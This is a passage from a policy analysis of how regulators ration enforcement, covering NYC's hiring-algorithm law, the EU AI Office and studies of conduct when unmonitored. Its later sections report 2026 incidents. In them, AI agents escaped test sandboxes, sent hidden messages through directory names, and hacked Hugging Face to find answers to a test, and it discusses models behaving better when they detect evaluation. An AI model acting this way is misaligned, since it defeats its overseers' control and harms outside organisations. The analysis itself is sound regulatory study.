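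Many regulators try to resist these pressures by scoring firms and activities for risk and focusing on those with the highest scores. Julia Black and Robert Baldwin point out in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (2010) that these scores measure risks to the regulator's own objectives, so they depend on how the regulator understands its job and which failures politicians will forgive. They also warn that scoring favours familiar risks over new ones. For example, before July 2026, a score based on past incidents would have put the risk of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems close to zero. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI that month as the first documented case.

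*How policy growth affects policy implementation* (Christoph Knill, Yves Steinebach and Dionys Zink, 2024) describes how legislatures add policies faster than they add staff to carry them out, so agencies fall behind and start choosing which tasks to do properly. How much an agency neglects depends on whether politicians can shift the blame for failures onto it, whether it can get more resources, and how much harder its staff will work to make up the shortfall.

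Legislators can also change an agency's workload directly. The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but it also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It addresses a harm that has identifiable victims and had caused public outrage, and it took effect a year before the first of the postponed rules.

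New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is an example of an agency with too few staff to fully enforce its laws. The office that handles its worker-protection laws had 13 investigators at the end of 2025, according to the department's *Worker Protection Metrics*. That year it received 2,494 complaints, opened 477 investigations, or about 37 for each investigator, and filed 11 cases. Investigations were not proportional to complaints. The office received 525 complaints about paid time off and opened 305 investigations on that subject, but it opened only 66 investigations under the laws protecting delivery workers, which drew 734 complaints. Part of the gap may exist because the office attaches some complaints to investigations already under way.

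The figures have no row for the city's law on hiring algorithms, which the department also enforces. Another division may handle it, but the law's history suggests that it was a low priority whichever division handled it.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 probably has the longest enforcement record of any law written specifically for AI. The city enacted it in late 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. It applies to employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the law's three duties. An employer must hire an independent auditor each year to test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, though the law doesn't require the tool to pass. The employer must also post a summary of the results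 on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

A few months after the law took effect, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked how many employers were complying. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

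An employer may have posted no audit because it doesn't use such software or because it decided that the law doesn't cover its use, so these numbers don't show that the employers without one broke the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can use the same software and have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify any that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues named "null compliance". They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

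The audits that employers did post had suspiciously good results. A bias audit reports impact ratios, which are each group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Several auditing firms also said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post the results.

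Compliance triage would explain that choice. An employer that hides a bad audit risks a fine of at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If the chance of punishment is 1%, the expected fine is about $5,500. An employer that posts the audit gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may be advising clients that breaking Local Law 144 is the smaller risk. Their data can't prove this, since employers with good results may simply be more willing to post them. Either way, employers are least likely to post audits of the tools with the worst results.

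The expected sanction can't explain how some employers responded to the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some had stopped using the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company in the Cornell survey used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Giving up a convenient piece of software is an easy way to be certain of complying, but a developer whose business is the regulated product may not have that option.

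Publication increased over time. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) found 116 public audits between July 2023 and early November 2024, although they had great difficulty locating them. That is still few for a city with so many employers.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department mostly waited for complaints. It received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Applicants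 rejected by an algorithm also rarely know that one was used, so they have little reason to complain.

The city department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The State Comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. City staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had offered expertise. The department had taken the 32 names from research by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of those companies had already published an audit. Its review therefore covered the companies that had done the most to comply and missed those that had posted nothing.

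The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. This reasoning is circular, since an agency that doesn't look for breaches will have little evidence of them. *Null Compliance* had faulted the law for giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law allowed this and that the department rarely did it. The department accepted ten of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators without them, and it did not commit to fully investigating the 17 potential breaches.

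The law firm DLA Piper told clients that the Comptroller's report indicated what the city might check next, and advised them not to assume that an existing audit was good enough. By November 2026 the department also had a larger budget and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists his early priorities as pricing, subscription cancellation, algorithmic decisions and worker protection. It recommends that companies check their cancellation process and inventory their pricing and hiring algorithms, while "keeping a close eye on DCWP's enforcement patterns". The bias-audit rules had not changed, but WilmerHale now had a reason to include hiring tools in its advice to clients. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

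### Enforcement of AI safety laws so far

The EU's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 people. On 24 August, it sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler, a lawyer writing from the providers' side, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The office now expected providers to have their documentation ready, and to have either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply with its three chapters. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their safety duties under Article 55. The office opened separate online tools for complaints and whistleblowers, so its later priorities will depend partly on who uses them.

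The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests in two speeches in October (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

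During the summer, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and in a separate incident an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission was looking into both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the scientific panel that advises the office held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that, as of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and formal investigations could open that month.

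In January 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of Elon Musk's company xAI over sexualised deepfakes of real people made with its chatbot, Grok. SB 53 had been in force for two weeks, but it does not cover sexual images, so Bonta had to rely on other laws.

The table sorts these actions by what prompted them and what they examine.

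| Authority | Target | Trigger | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | 32 employers | Lists published by outside researchers | Bias audits and their publication |
| California attorney general | xAI | Public outcry over deepfakes | Sexual images, under laws other than SB 53 |
| EU AI Office | Providers of general-purpose models | New powers from 2 August 2026 | Documentation; for the most capable models, the Article 55 duties |
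| EU AI Office | OpenAI and Anthropic | Agents that hacked outside organisations | Containment and testing of models |
| California attorney general | OpenAI | The Hugging Face intrusion | An agent's escape during testing |

Three of the five followed an incident or a scandal. Only the August requests were routine supervision, and perhaps not entirely, because the AI Office sent them a month after the Hugging Face intrusion. The office might have asked about security anyway, because Article 55 requires it, but the question about models breaking out looks like a response to the summer's events.

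The AI Office's choice to ask about security and external evaluation is encouraging for safety. Both are expensive, hard to observe and close to the severe harms that the laws are meant to prevent, so a regulator that wanted easy cases would have chosen something else. But asking about a duty is very different from testing it. By early December 2026 the office had announced no fines or findings of breach under Article 55, so developers still had no case from which to estimate the expected sanction.

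Several duties have had even less attention. No authority is publicly known to have brought a case against a developer for ignoring its own safety framework, changing the framework without justification, filing an empty summary of internal-use risks, missing the deadline for an incident report, retaliating against a whistleblower or failing to protect model weights from theft. A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of ignoring its framework with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and the Hugging Face inquiries may yet cover some of these duties. The lack of cases is partly a matter of timing, since New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until January 2027. But SB 53 has applied for most of a year, and the neglected duties are mainly those whose breach produces no document that an outsider can inspect and no victim who can complain.

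The obvious conclusion for other developers to draw from the treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic is that they should contain their test environments better, and the threat of a fine of 3% of turnover gives them a strong reason to do so. But they might also learn to hide incidents. OpenAI had publicly confirmed its incident and both companies had volunteered documents, yet both now face possible investigation. A company that discovered a similar escape with no outside victim might conclude that it would be safer to say nothing. The AI Office can discourage this by treating concealed incidents much more harshly than reported ones, but it needs a case in which to show that it will.

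### Whether to announce priorities

If firms respond to enforcement priorities, a regulator has to decide how much to tell them. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) showed that secrecy is sometimes the wrong choice, even though a firm that knows what inspectors will check can neglect the rest. In Lazear's model, a city has Z miles of road and G police officers, each of whom can patrol one mile. A driver gains V from each mile of speeding and pays a fine of K if caught.

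If the officers' locations are secret, the chance of meeting one on any mile is G/Z and the expected fine is KG/Z. When that exceeds V, nobody speeds anywhere. When it is less than V, everybody speeds everywhere. If the city announces the locations, drivers obey the limit on the G patrolled miles, provided that K is greater than V, and speed on all the others. Announcing is therefore better when

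KG/Z < V < K,

and secrecy is better when KG/Z is greater than V.

The same reasoning applies to a firm with ten duties. Suppose neglecting any one of them saves the firm $200,000, and an inspector who checks a duty always finds a breach if there is one.

| Duties the regulator can check | Fine | Expected fine per neglected duty, if checks are secret | Duties performed if secret | Duties performed if announced |
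|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $100,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $1 million | $300,000 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | $3 million | $300,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | $150,000 | $45,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the regulator checks one duty, keeps its choice secret and sets the fine at $1 million, the firm risks neglecting all ten duties. If the regulator checks three duties in secret, the firm complies with all ten, but if it announced which three, the firm would neglect the other seven. Tripling the fine instead of the number of checks also makes the firm comply with all ten, provided the choice stays secret. If the fine is smaller than what the firm saves by neglecting a duty, the firm neglects that duty even when it knows the regulator will check it.

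The regulator can also announce a group of duties and keep secret which of them it will check. Lazear allows for this in a more general version of the model, and notes that the California Highway Patrol did something similar on the July 4 weekend of 2004, when it named 250 miles of Interstate 80 as its target for drunk drivers. In the first row of the table, suppose the regulator names four duties and says it will use its single check on one of them. Each then has a 25% chance of being checked, and the expected fine for neglecting it is $250,000, which is more than the firm would save. The firm performs all four, compared with one if the regulator names the exact duty and none if it names nothing. A small regulator can therefore get the most compliance by publishing a short list and choosing from it at random.

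Fines under the AI laws differ so much that, in the model, secret checks work better in Europe and announced checks work better in California. Suppose a developer has twelve duties and the regulator checks one at random. With the $900 million European fine from the earlier invented example, the expected fine for each neglected duty is $75 million. That is more than the $20 million cost of securing model weights, and the developer would comply with every duty if the regulator kept its choice secret. In California the fine is about $1 million, so the expected fine is only $83,000, too little to justify writing even a $500,000 safety framework. The developer would write the framework if California announced that it would check it. But even an announced check would not justify a $5 million assessment of internal use, because the assessment costs more than the fine.

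These results assume that inspectors notice breaches, and New York's missed most of them. If the AI Office caught only one breach in 17, roughly the city's record among the 32 companies, the expected fine under secrecy would fall from $75 million to about $4.4 million. The developer would then skip both the internal-use assessment and the security work. If the office announced that it would check security, the expected fine for neglecting it would be about $53 million even at that detection rate, and the developer would do the work. A new regulator that is still learning how to evaluate models therefore has a stronger case for announcing its priorities than the size of its fines suggests. Virkkunen's speeches had much the same effect as an announcement, since every developer could learn from them which three subjects the office was asking about.

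In Lazear's model, drivers treat every mile alike, and all miles count equally, however dangerous they are. AI duties, however, differ greatly in the harm they prevent. A regulator that announces checks on containment and security may leave the public safer even if firms comply less with paperwork duties, whereas one that announces checks on release reports may leave the public less safe. In Lazear's tax version of the model, when auditors are few, secrecy about what will be audited deters nobody but brings in more money, because people cheat on everything and pay fines whenever an audit catches them. An agency that judges itself by the fines it collects would therefore choose secrecy.

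A regulator can also concentrate on some firms instead of some duties. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, give an example with 100 citizens. Fifty obey the law whatever the police do, and the other 50 offend unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people and can't tell the two types apart. If they check at random, everyone faces a 50% risk, all 50 potential offenders go ahead, and the crime rate is 50%. Suppose instead that half the citizens of each type have brown eyes, and the police announce that they will check only brown-eyed people, and all of them. The 25 brown-eyed potential offenders stop, the 25 blue-eyed ones carry on, and the crime rate falls to 25%. The choice of eye colour is arbitrary, and the crackdown works because the police announce it beforehand.

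Eeckhout and colleagues tested the idea on speed checks in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where the police published the places and approximate times of some radar controls in advance. The records, from 2000 to 2003, cover 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. The announced checks rotated around the province fairly mechanically and did not appear to target roads where people drove faster, so the economists could compare drivers on announced and unannounced stretches to estimate how much the checks deterred speeding. They concluded that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement was close to its cost.

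An AI regulator could copy this by drawing two or three developers at random each year and announcing a full examination of their security. Random selection would reach companies that have had no scandal, which, judging by the record so far, are otherwise unlikely to be examined. But crackdowns work only if people can't easily leave the targeted group, as the citizens in the example can't change their eye colour. A developer that has been selected can't leave the group, but it can move its engineers. If the regulator announces a security examination for March, the company may prepare by taking people off the safety tests for a model due in April.

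## Duties performed where regulators cannot see them

An announced inspection shows how a firm behaves while somebody is checking. To learn how it behaves the rest of the time, researchers need other data that the regulated party did not plan for, and they have found it in satellite readings, gaps in official records and the position of monitoring stations along rivers. Conduct was usually worse where or when nobody measured it, but the difference ranged from tiny to enormous, and in several of the studies the parties behaving worse were local governments rather than firms.

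### Air monitors that run one day in six

The EPA uses filters, which staff collect by hand and send to a laboratory, to judge whether a county's air meets the federal limits on airborne particles. Daily sampling costs about twice as much as sampling every sixth day, so the EPA lets many stations follow the six-day schedule, and it publishes each year's dates in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used a NASA satellite to compare the air on sampled and unsampled days around 1,193 of these stations from 2001 to 2013.

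Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unsampled days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Hardly anything else in a city runs on a six-day cycle, and Zou's further checks also suggest that the sampling schedule caused the gap. There was no gap around stations that sampled every day, or around stations that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a station closed, the gap around it disappeared, mainly because the air got worse on what had been sampling days. People had apparently been reducing pollution on sampling days without increasing it on other days.

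The gap was more than 7% in counties whose readings the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap in counties whose readings had been far below it. Zou takes this as a sign that local governments were involved, since factories rarely see last month's readings, while the local agencies that run the monitors do. State and local governments also have a strong incentive to avoid violations, because a county that fails the standard faces costly restrictions on new factories and can lose federal highway money if the failure continues.

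Local agencies can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue one on a sampling day. That is only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings probably explain a small part of the gap. Some firms may also have contributed to the gap, which tended to be largest in counties with many makers of wood products. These firms often run below capacity and can presumably cut output for a day without much trouble. Around stations that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which supports measuring more often or continuously.

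### Air monitors that stop on bad days

In September 2013, officials closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey in political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. Around that time, a state air monitor on the roof of a nearby firehouse in Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed faulty equipment. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether the monitor tended to stop recording when the air was bad.

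Mu and colleagues used one city's pollution alerts to identify days when officials expected dirty air. The city's monitor normally captured 88% of its required data, but it captured 28 percentage points less on the days of the 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014. They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors across the country, comparing each one's record on alert days with its record on randomly chosen dates. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor was 64% more likely to look suspicious if its county was already in breach of the standard.

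Government was clearly the responsible party here. State and local agencies run these monitors, forecast the pollution and suffer the consequences of a high reading. EPA officials suggested to the researchers that the agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance before a polluted spell, to prepare for it. Mu and colleagues reply that any such maintenance made the monitors miss the peaks. Agencies also face little penalty under federal rules for missing data. A monitor can typically miss up to 25% of its samples in each quarter, and if it misses more, the EPA in practice treats the county much like one that meets the standard.

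### Rivers, nursing homes and cars

A station that measures water quality in a river detects pollution only from upstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang, 2020) compares factories just upstream of monitoring stations with factories just downstream. The upstream polluters emitted at least 57% less organic pollution, and their productivity was at least 24% lower. The productivity difference did not exist in clean industries, and it appeared only after the central government tied officials' promotions to the readings. The factories were therefore responding to local officials, who enforced the rules strictly upstream, where pollution affected the readings, and leniently downstream.

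This gap is far larger than the one Zou found. A factory stays in the same place on the river, so an official who wants better readings can make the upstream plants install equipment or cut production for good. An American county trying to lower its readings for one day in six can do much less, and the satellite averages any reduction over 100 square kilometres.

Nursing homes give a clearer example of firms responding. In 2002 the American government began publishing scores for some aspects of care in nursing homes across the country. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (2012), Susan Feng Lu compared care before and after the change and found that quality improved on the published measures but got worse on the unpublished ones, as Holmström and Milgrom's model of an employee with two tasks would predict. This result is more worrying for a regulator than Zou's because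 measuring some kinds of care seems to have made the rest worse, whereas the air on unsampled days was about as dirty as it would have been without any monitor.

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, a test the software did not detect.

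None of these studies concerns AI, and a city can discourage driving one day in six more easily than a developer can make its safety work rigorous on that schedule. The nursing homes are probably the closest match, because they too were firms with limited staff and many tasks, only some of which the public could see. But like New Jersey's air agency, a frontier developer runs most of the tests itself, decides when to run them and suffers the consequences if the results are bad.

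AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result. A developer could therefore end up with a product that passes tests by behaving better during them, as Volkswagen's cars did, even though none of its engineers intended it.

### The unmeasured parts of AI development

Most of what the state laws make public appears when a model is released, on a date the developer chooses. Most of the work that determines whether the model is safe happens before that date or well after it.

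| Part of development | What outsiders can learn under the laws | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A summary of the training content | What the model does during training and whether anybody is watching it |
| Testing before release | A summary of the risk assessment, published with the model | Tests that the developer dropped, rushed or ran on models it never released |
| Internal use | Nothing public; a state office receives a confidential summary | How much the models do unsupervised, and with what access |
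| Security of model weights | A description of the developer's practices | Whether the practices would stop a thief |
| Monitoring after release | Little beyond the incidents that victims or users make public | Misuse that the developer missed or did not look for |

An outsider with a subscription can test a released model, as the West Virginia researchers tested the cars, but nobody outside the company can test a model that exists only on the developer's computers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models. They point out that internal models will usually be more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards.

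### What developers must disclose about internal use

Large frontier developers must send states confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, but these summaries can be very thin. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page run by California's emergency-services office (Cal OES), quotes the duty to send "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk". A developer that barely assesses its risks can truthfully send a reassuring paragraph and avoid the longer, possibly alarming summary that a thorough assessment would require.

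Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessment contains, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. This closely resembles the case of the air monitors, where the party that might fail the test can also avoid failing by collecting less data. The developer's duty to follow its own safety framework is only a partial safeguard, because the developer writes the framework.

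Providers that follow the EU's Code of Practice must give slightly more detail. Their report to the AI Office on each model must describe how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026), neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose or make public.

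Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer disclose facts such as how long its models typically work without human direction, what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, which uses it forbids, and whether it has tested if a model can fool the software that monitors it. The public would get a general summary, and regulators or trusted outsiders would get the details. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers have reasons to resist, because details of internal work could help competitors and admitting to leaving models unsupervised for days will attract scrutiny. They also report that outside access helped in one case, when David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

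Even an honest and detailed summary may not reach anyone who can use it. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict the sharing of these summaries. A state office that learned of a surprising advance at a developer might be unable to tell federal national security officials.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The events of July 2026 tested these laws on a model the public had never seen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) gives the company's account. In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models it did not plan to release. Agents built on these models could act on a computer as well as write text, but OpenAI meant them to work without internet access and, in many cases, without contact with one another. During training, the agents found ways around both restrictions and began leaving messages for each other on an internal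 service.

An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next problem did not know how significant those findings were. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Security staff closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests. By 8 July the agents were online again.

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full capability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on the hard ones looked for answers elsewhere, guessed that Hugging Face might have them, and broke in. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, but the break-in did not improve their scores. One of the unreleased research models did most of this, while agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial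 model, played a smaller part.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but did not know which model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. It traced the attack to one of its models on 20 July, notified Hugging Face and told the public the next day.

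OpenAI's account also contains a comparison much like Zou's. The company already had software that read its agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the model's tendency to break into other systems could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

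Safeguards were therefore much weaker where regulators could not see them, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI had ranked its duties by the likely penalty. Removing the filters that stop a model from hacking is a reasonable way to measure how well it can hack. That reason does not apply to the monitoring, because software that only reads an agent's reasoning would not have affected the measurement.

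### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer, and Arnold and Llerena find each of its conditions uncertain.

The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But deception is hard to define, and they may have used every means available without trying to hide anything. The law exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, and commentators disagree about whether this test qualified. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exemption probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed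 the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They think the requirement that catastrophic risk be materially greater is the hardest to meet, because the damage was small and far short of mass injury.

Arnold and Llerena's article appeared in July, before OpenAI published an account in August that makes the question somewhat harder to settle. OpenAI describes agents that encoded messages in directory names and agents that reasoned about whether their actions were authorised. It also calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that current models could cause a loss of control. A prosecutor could use those statements to argue that the incident did show a greater catastrophic risk. But a developer has to decide within 15 days of discovering an incident whether to report it, when it may know little about what the model was doing. Arnold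 and Llerena object that the law requires the developer to know, before it reports, what the report is supposed to reveal.

The public would not have learned much from a report either, because *SB 53* requires little more than a date and a short description, and it exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The New York and Illinois laws share California's definition and would have left the same gap if they had been in force.

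The narrow definition was a political choice. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The San Francisco news site Mission Local found that, besides the Hugging Face intrusion, SB 53 did not cover incidents revealed later, in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained access to other organisations' systems and OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May.

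### Whether Europe's research exemption applies

The EU's duty to report serious incidents is broader, but it may not cover a model that was never put on the market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, combines this exclusion with the definitions of "provider" (a company that places a model on the market) and "placing on the market" (supplying a model in the EU for the first time). On that reading, the duties to test a model, secure it and report its incidents begin only at release. OpenAI described the main model in the intrusion as a research prototype it never intended to release, so those duties might never have begun.

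Other lawyers disagree. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models a company uses only internally. This view has some support in one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that courts use to interpret it. Under that recital, the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. This implies that the duties apply to some internal uses. A model that writes the code for a company's next commercial model could well be essential to a product, but the case is weaker for a prototype taking an exam.

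The exemption is harder for OpenAI to rely on because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market when its agents took part in the incident. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident but that similar ones in future may not have to be reported. OpenAI did tell the European AI Office about it. If only the prototype had been involved, the argument for a duty to report would have been weaker, even though the harm to Hugging Face might have been nearly the same.

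It is also unclear whether the break-in counts as a "serious incident". The definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, but the firm notes that the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. The Commission has tried to make reporting less frightening. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it published a reporting template and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually settle some of these points. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) noted that legal experts still disputed whether the Act applied.

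### What OpenAI and legislators proposed

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents" (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). It used "serious incidents" to mean conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development, to stop models from circumventing a developer's internal controls.

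OpenAI's proposal would extend the law to training and testing, two of the least visible parts of development. But it concentrates on the kind of incident OpenAI had just had, and its passage on monitoring does not require developers to tell the state what they find. OpenAI may also have a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he added that the protections might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

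Nair reported for the news site Forkast that in September OpenAI endorsed four Californian bills then awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. One would require independent assessments of AI risks, another would set standards for AI auditors, and the other two dealt with child safety and biological threats. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it a strong law but that the work was not finished. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the state had designed the law to be updated as threats changed.

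The federal FRONTIER Act would close more of the reporting gap. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a version with a 72-hour deadline and four independent definitions of a critical safety incident, three of which require no harm. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require developers to report unexpected events that reveal security failures or dangerous abilities, including in models that the public can't use. To limit the burden, they suggest letting developers send a short notice first and the details later, and group less urgent events into periodic reports.

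### Why OpenAI disclosed it anyway

OpenAI disclosed more in California than the threat of punishment made worthwhile. The state's law probably did not require a report, so the expected fine for silence was close to zero, while going public was certain to bring bad press and likely to bring investigations. OpenAI still told the public within about a day of making the connection. It later published a long account admitting that its staff had missed warning signs in May. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called significant cost, before any authority had fined it.

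Silence would have been risky for other reasons, though. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, cites Reuters reporting that Hugging Face had gone public and called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, and investigators might well have traced them to OpenAI. A company in that position can expect to fare better by confessing than by being found out, whatever SB 53 requires. The EU may also have required a report. Once OpenAI had said something, it faced pressure to give further details, including from Helen Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*.

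A smaller disclosure is better evidence of motives other than fear of enforcement. On 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI revealed that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. KQED's account mentions no victim who might have exposed that incident. A wish to warn others, keep the trust of customers and employees, or be seen as candid would explain the disclosure better than fear of a fine.

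These motives did not lead firms to disclose everything. The public learned of the German website from Reuters, months after the event. In late July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had reported no escapes. They may have had none, but no law then in force would have required them to tell the public about one.

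## Meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose

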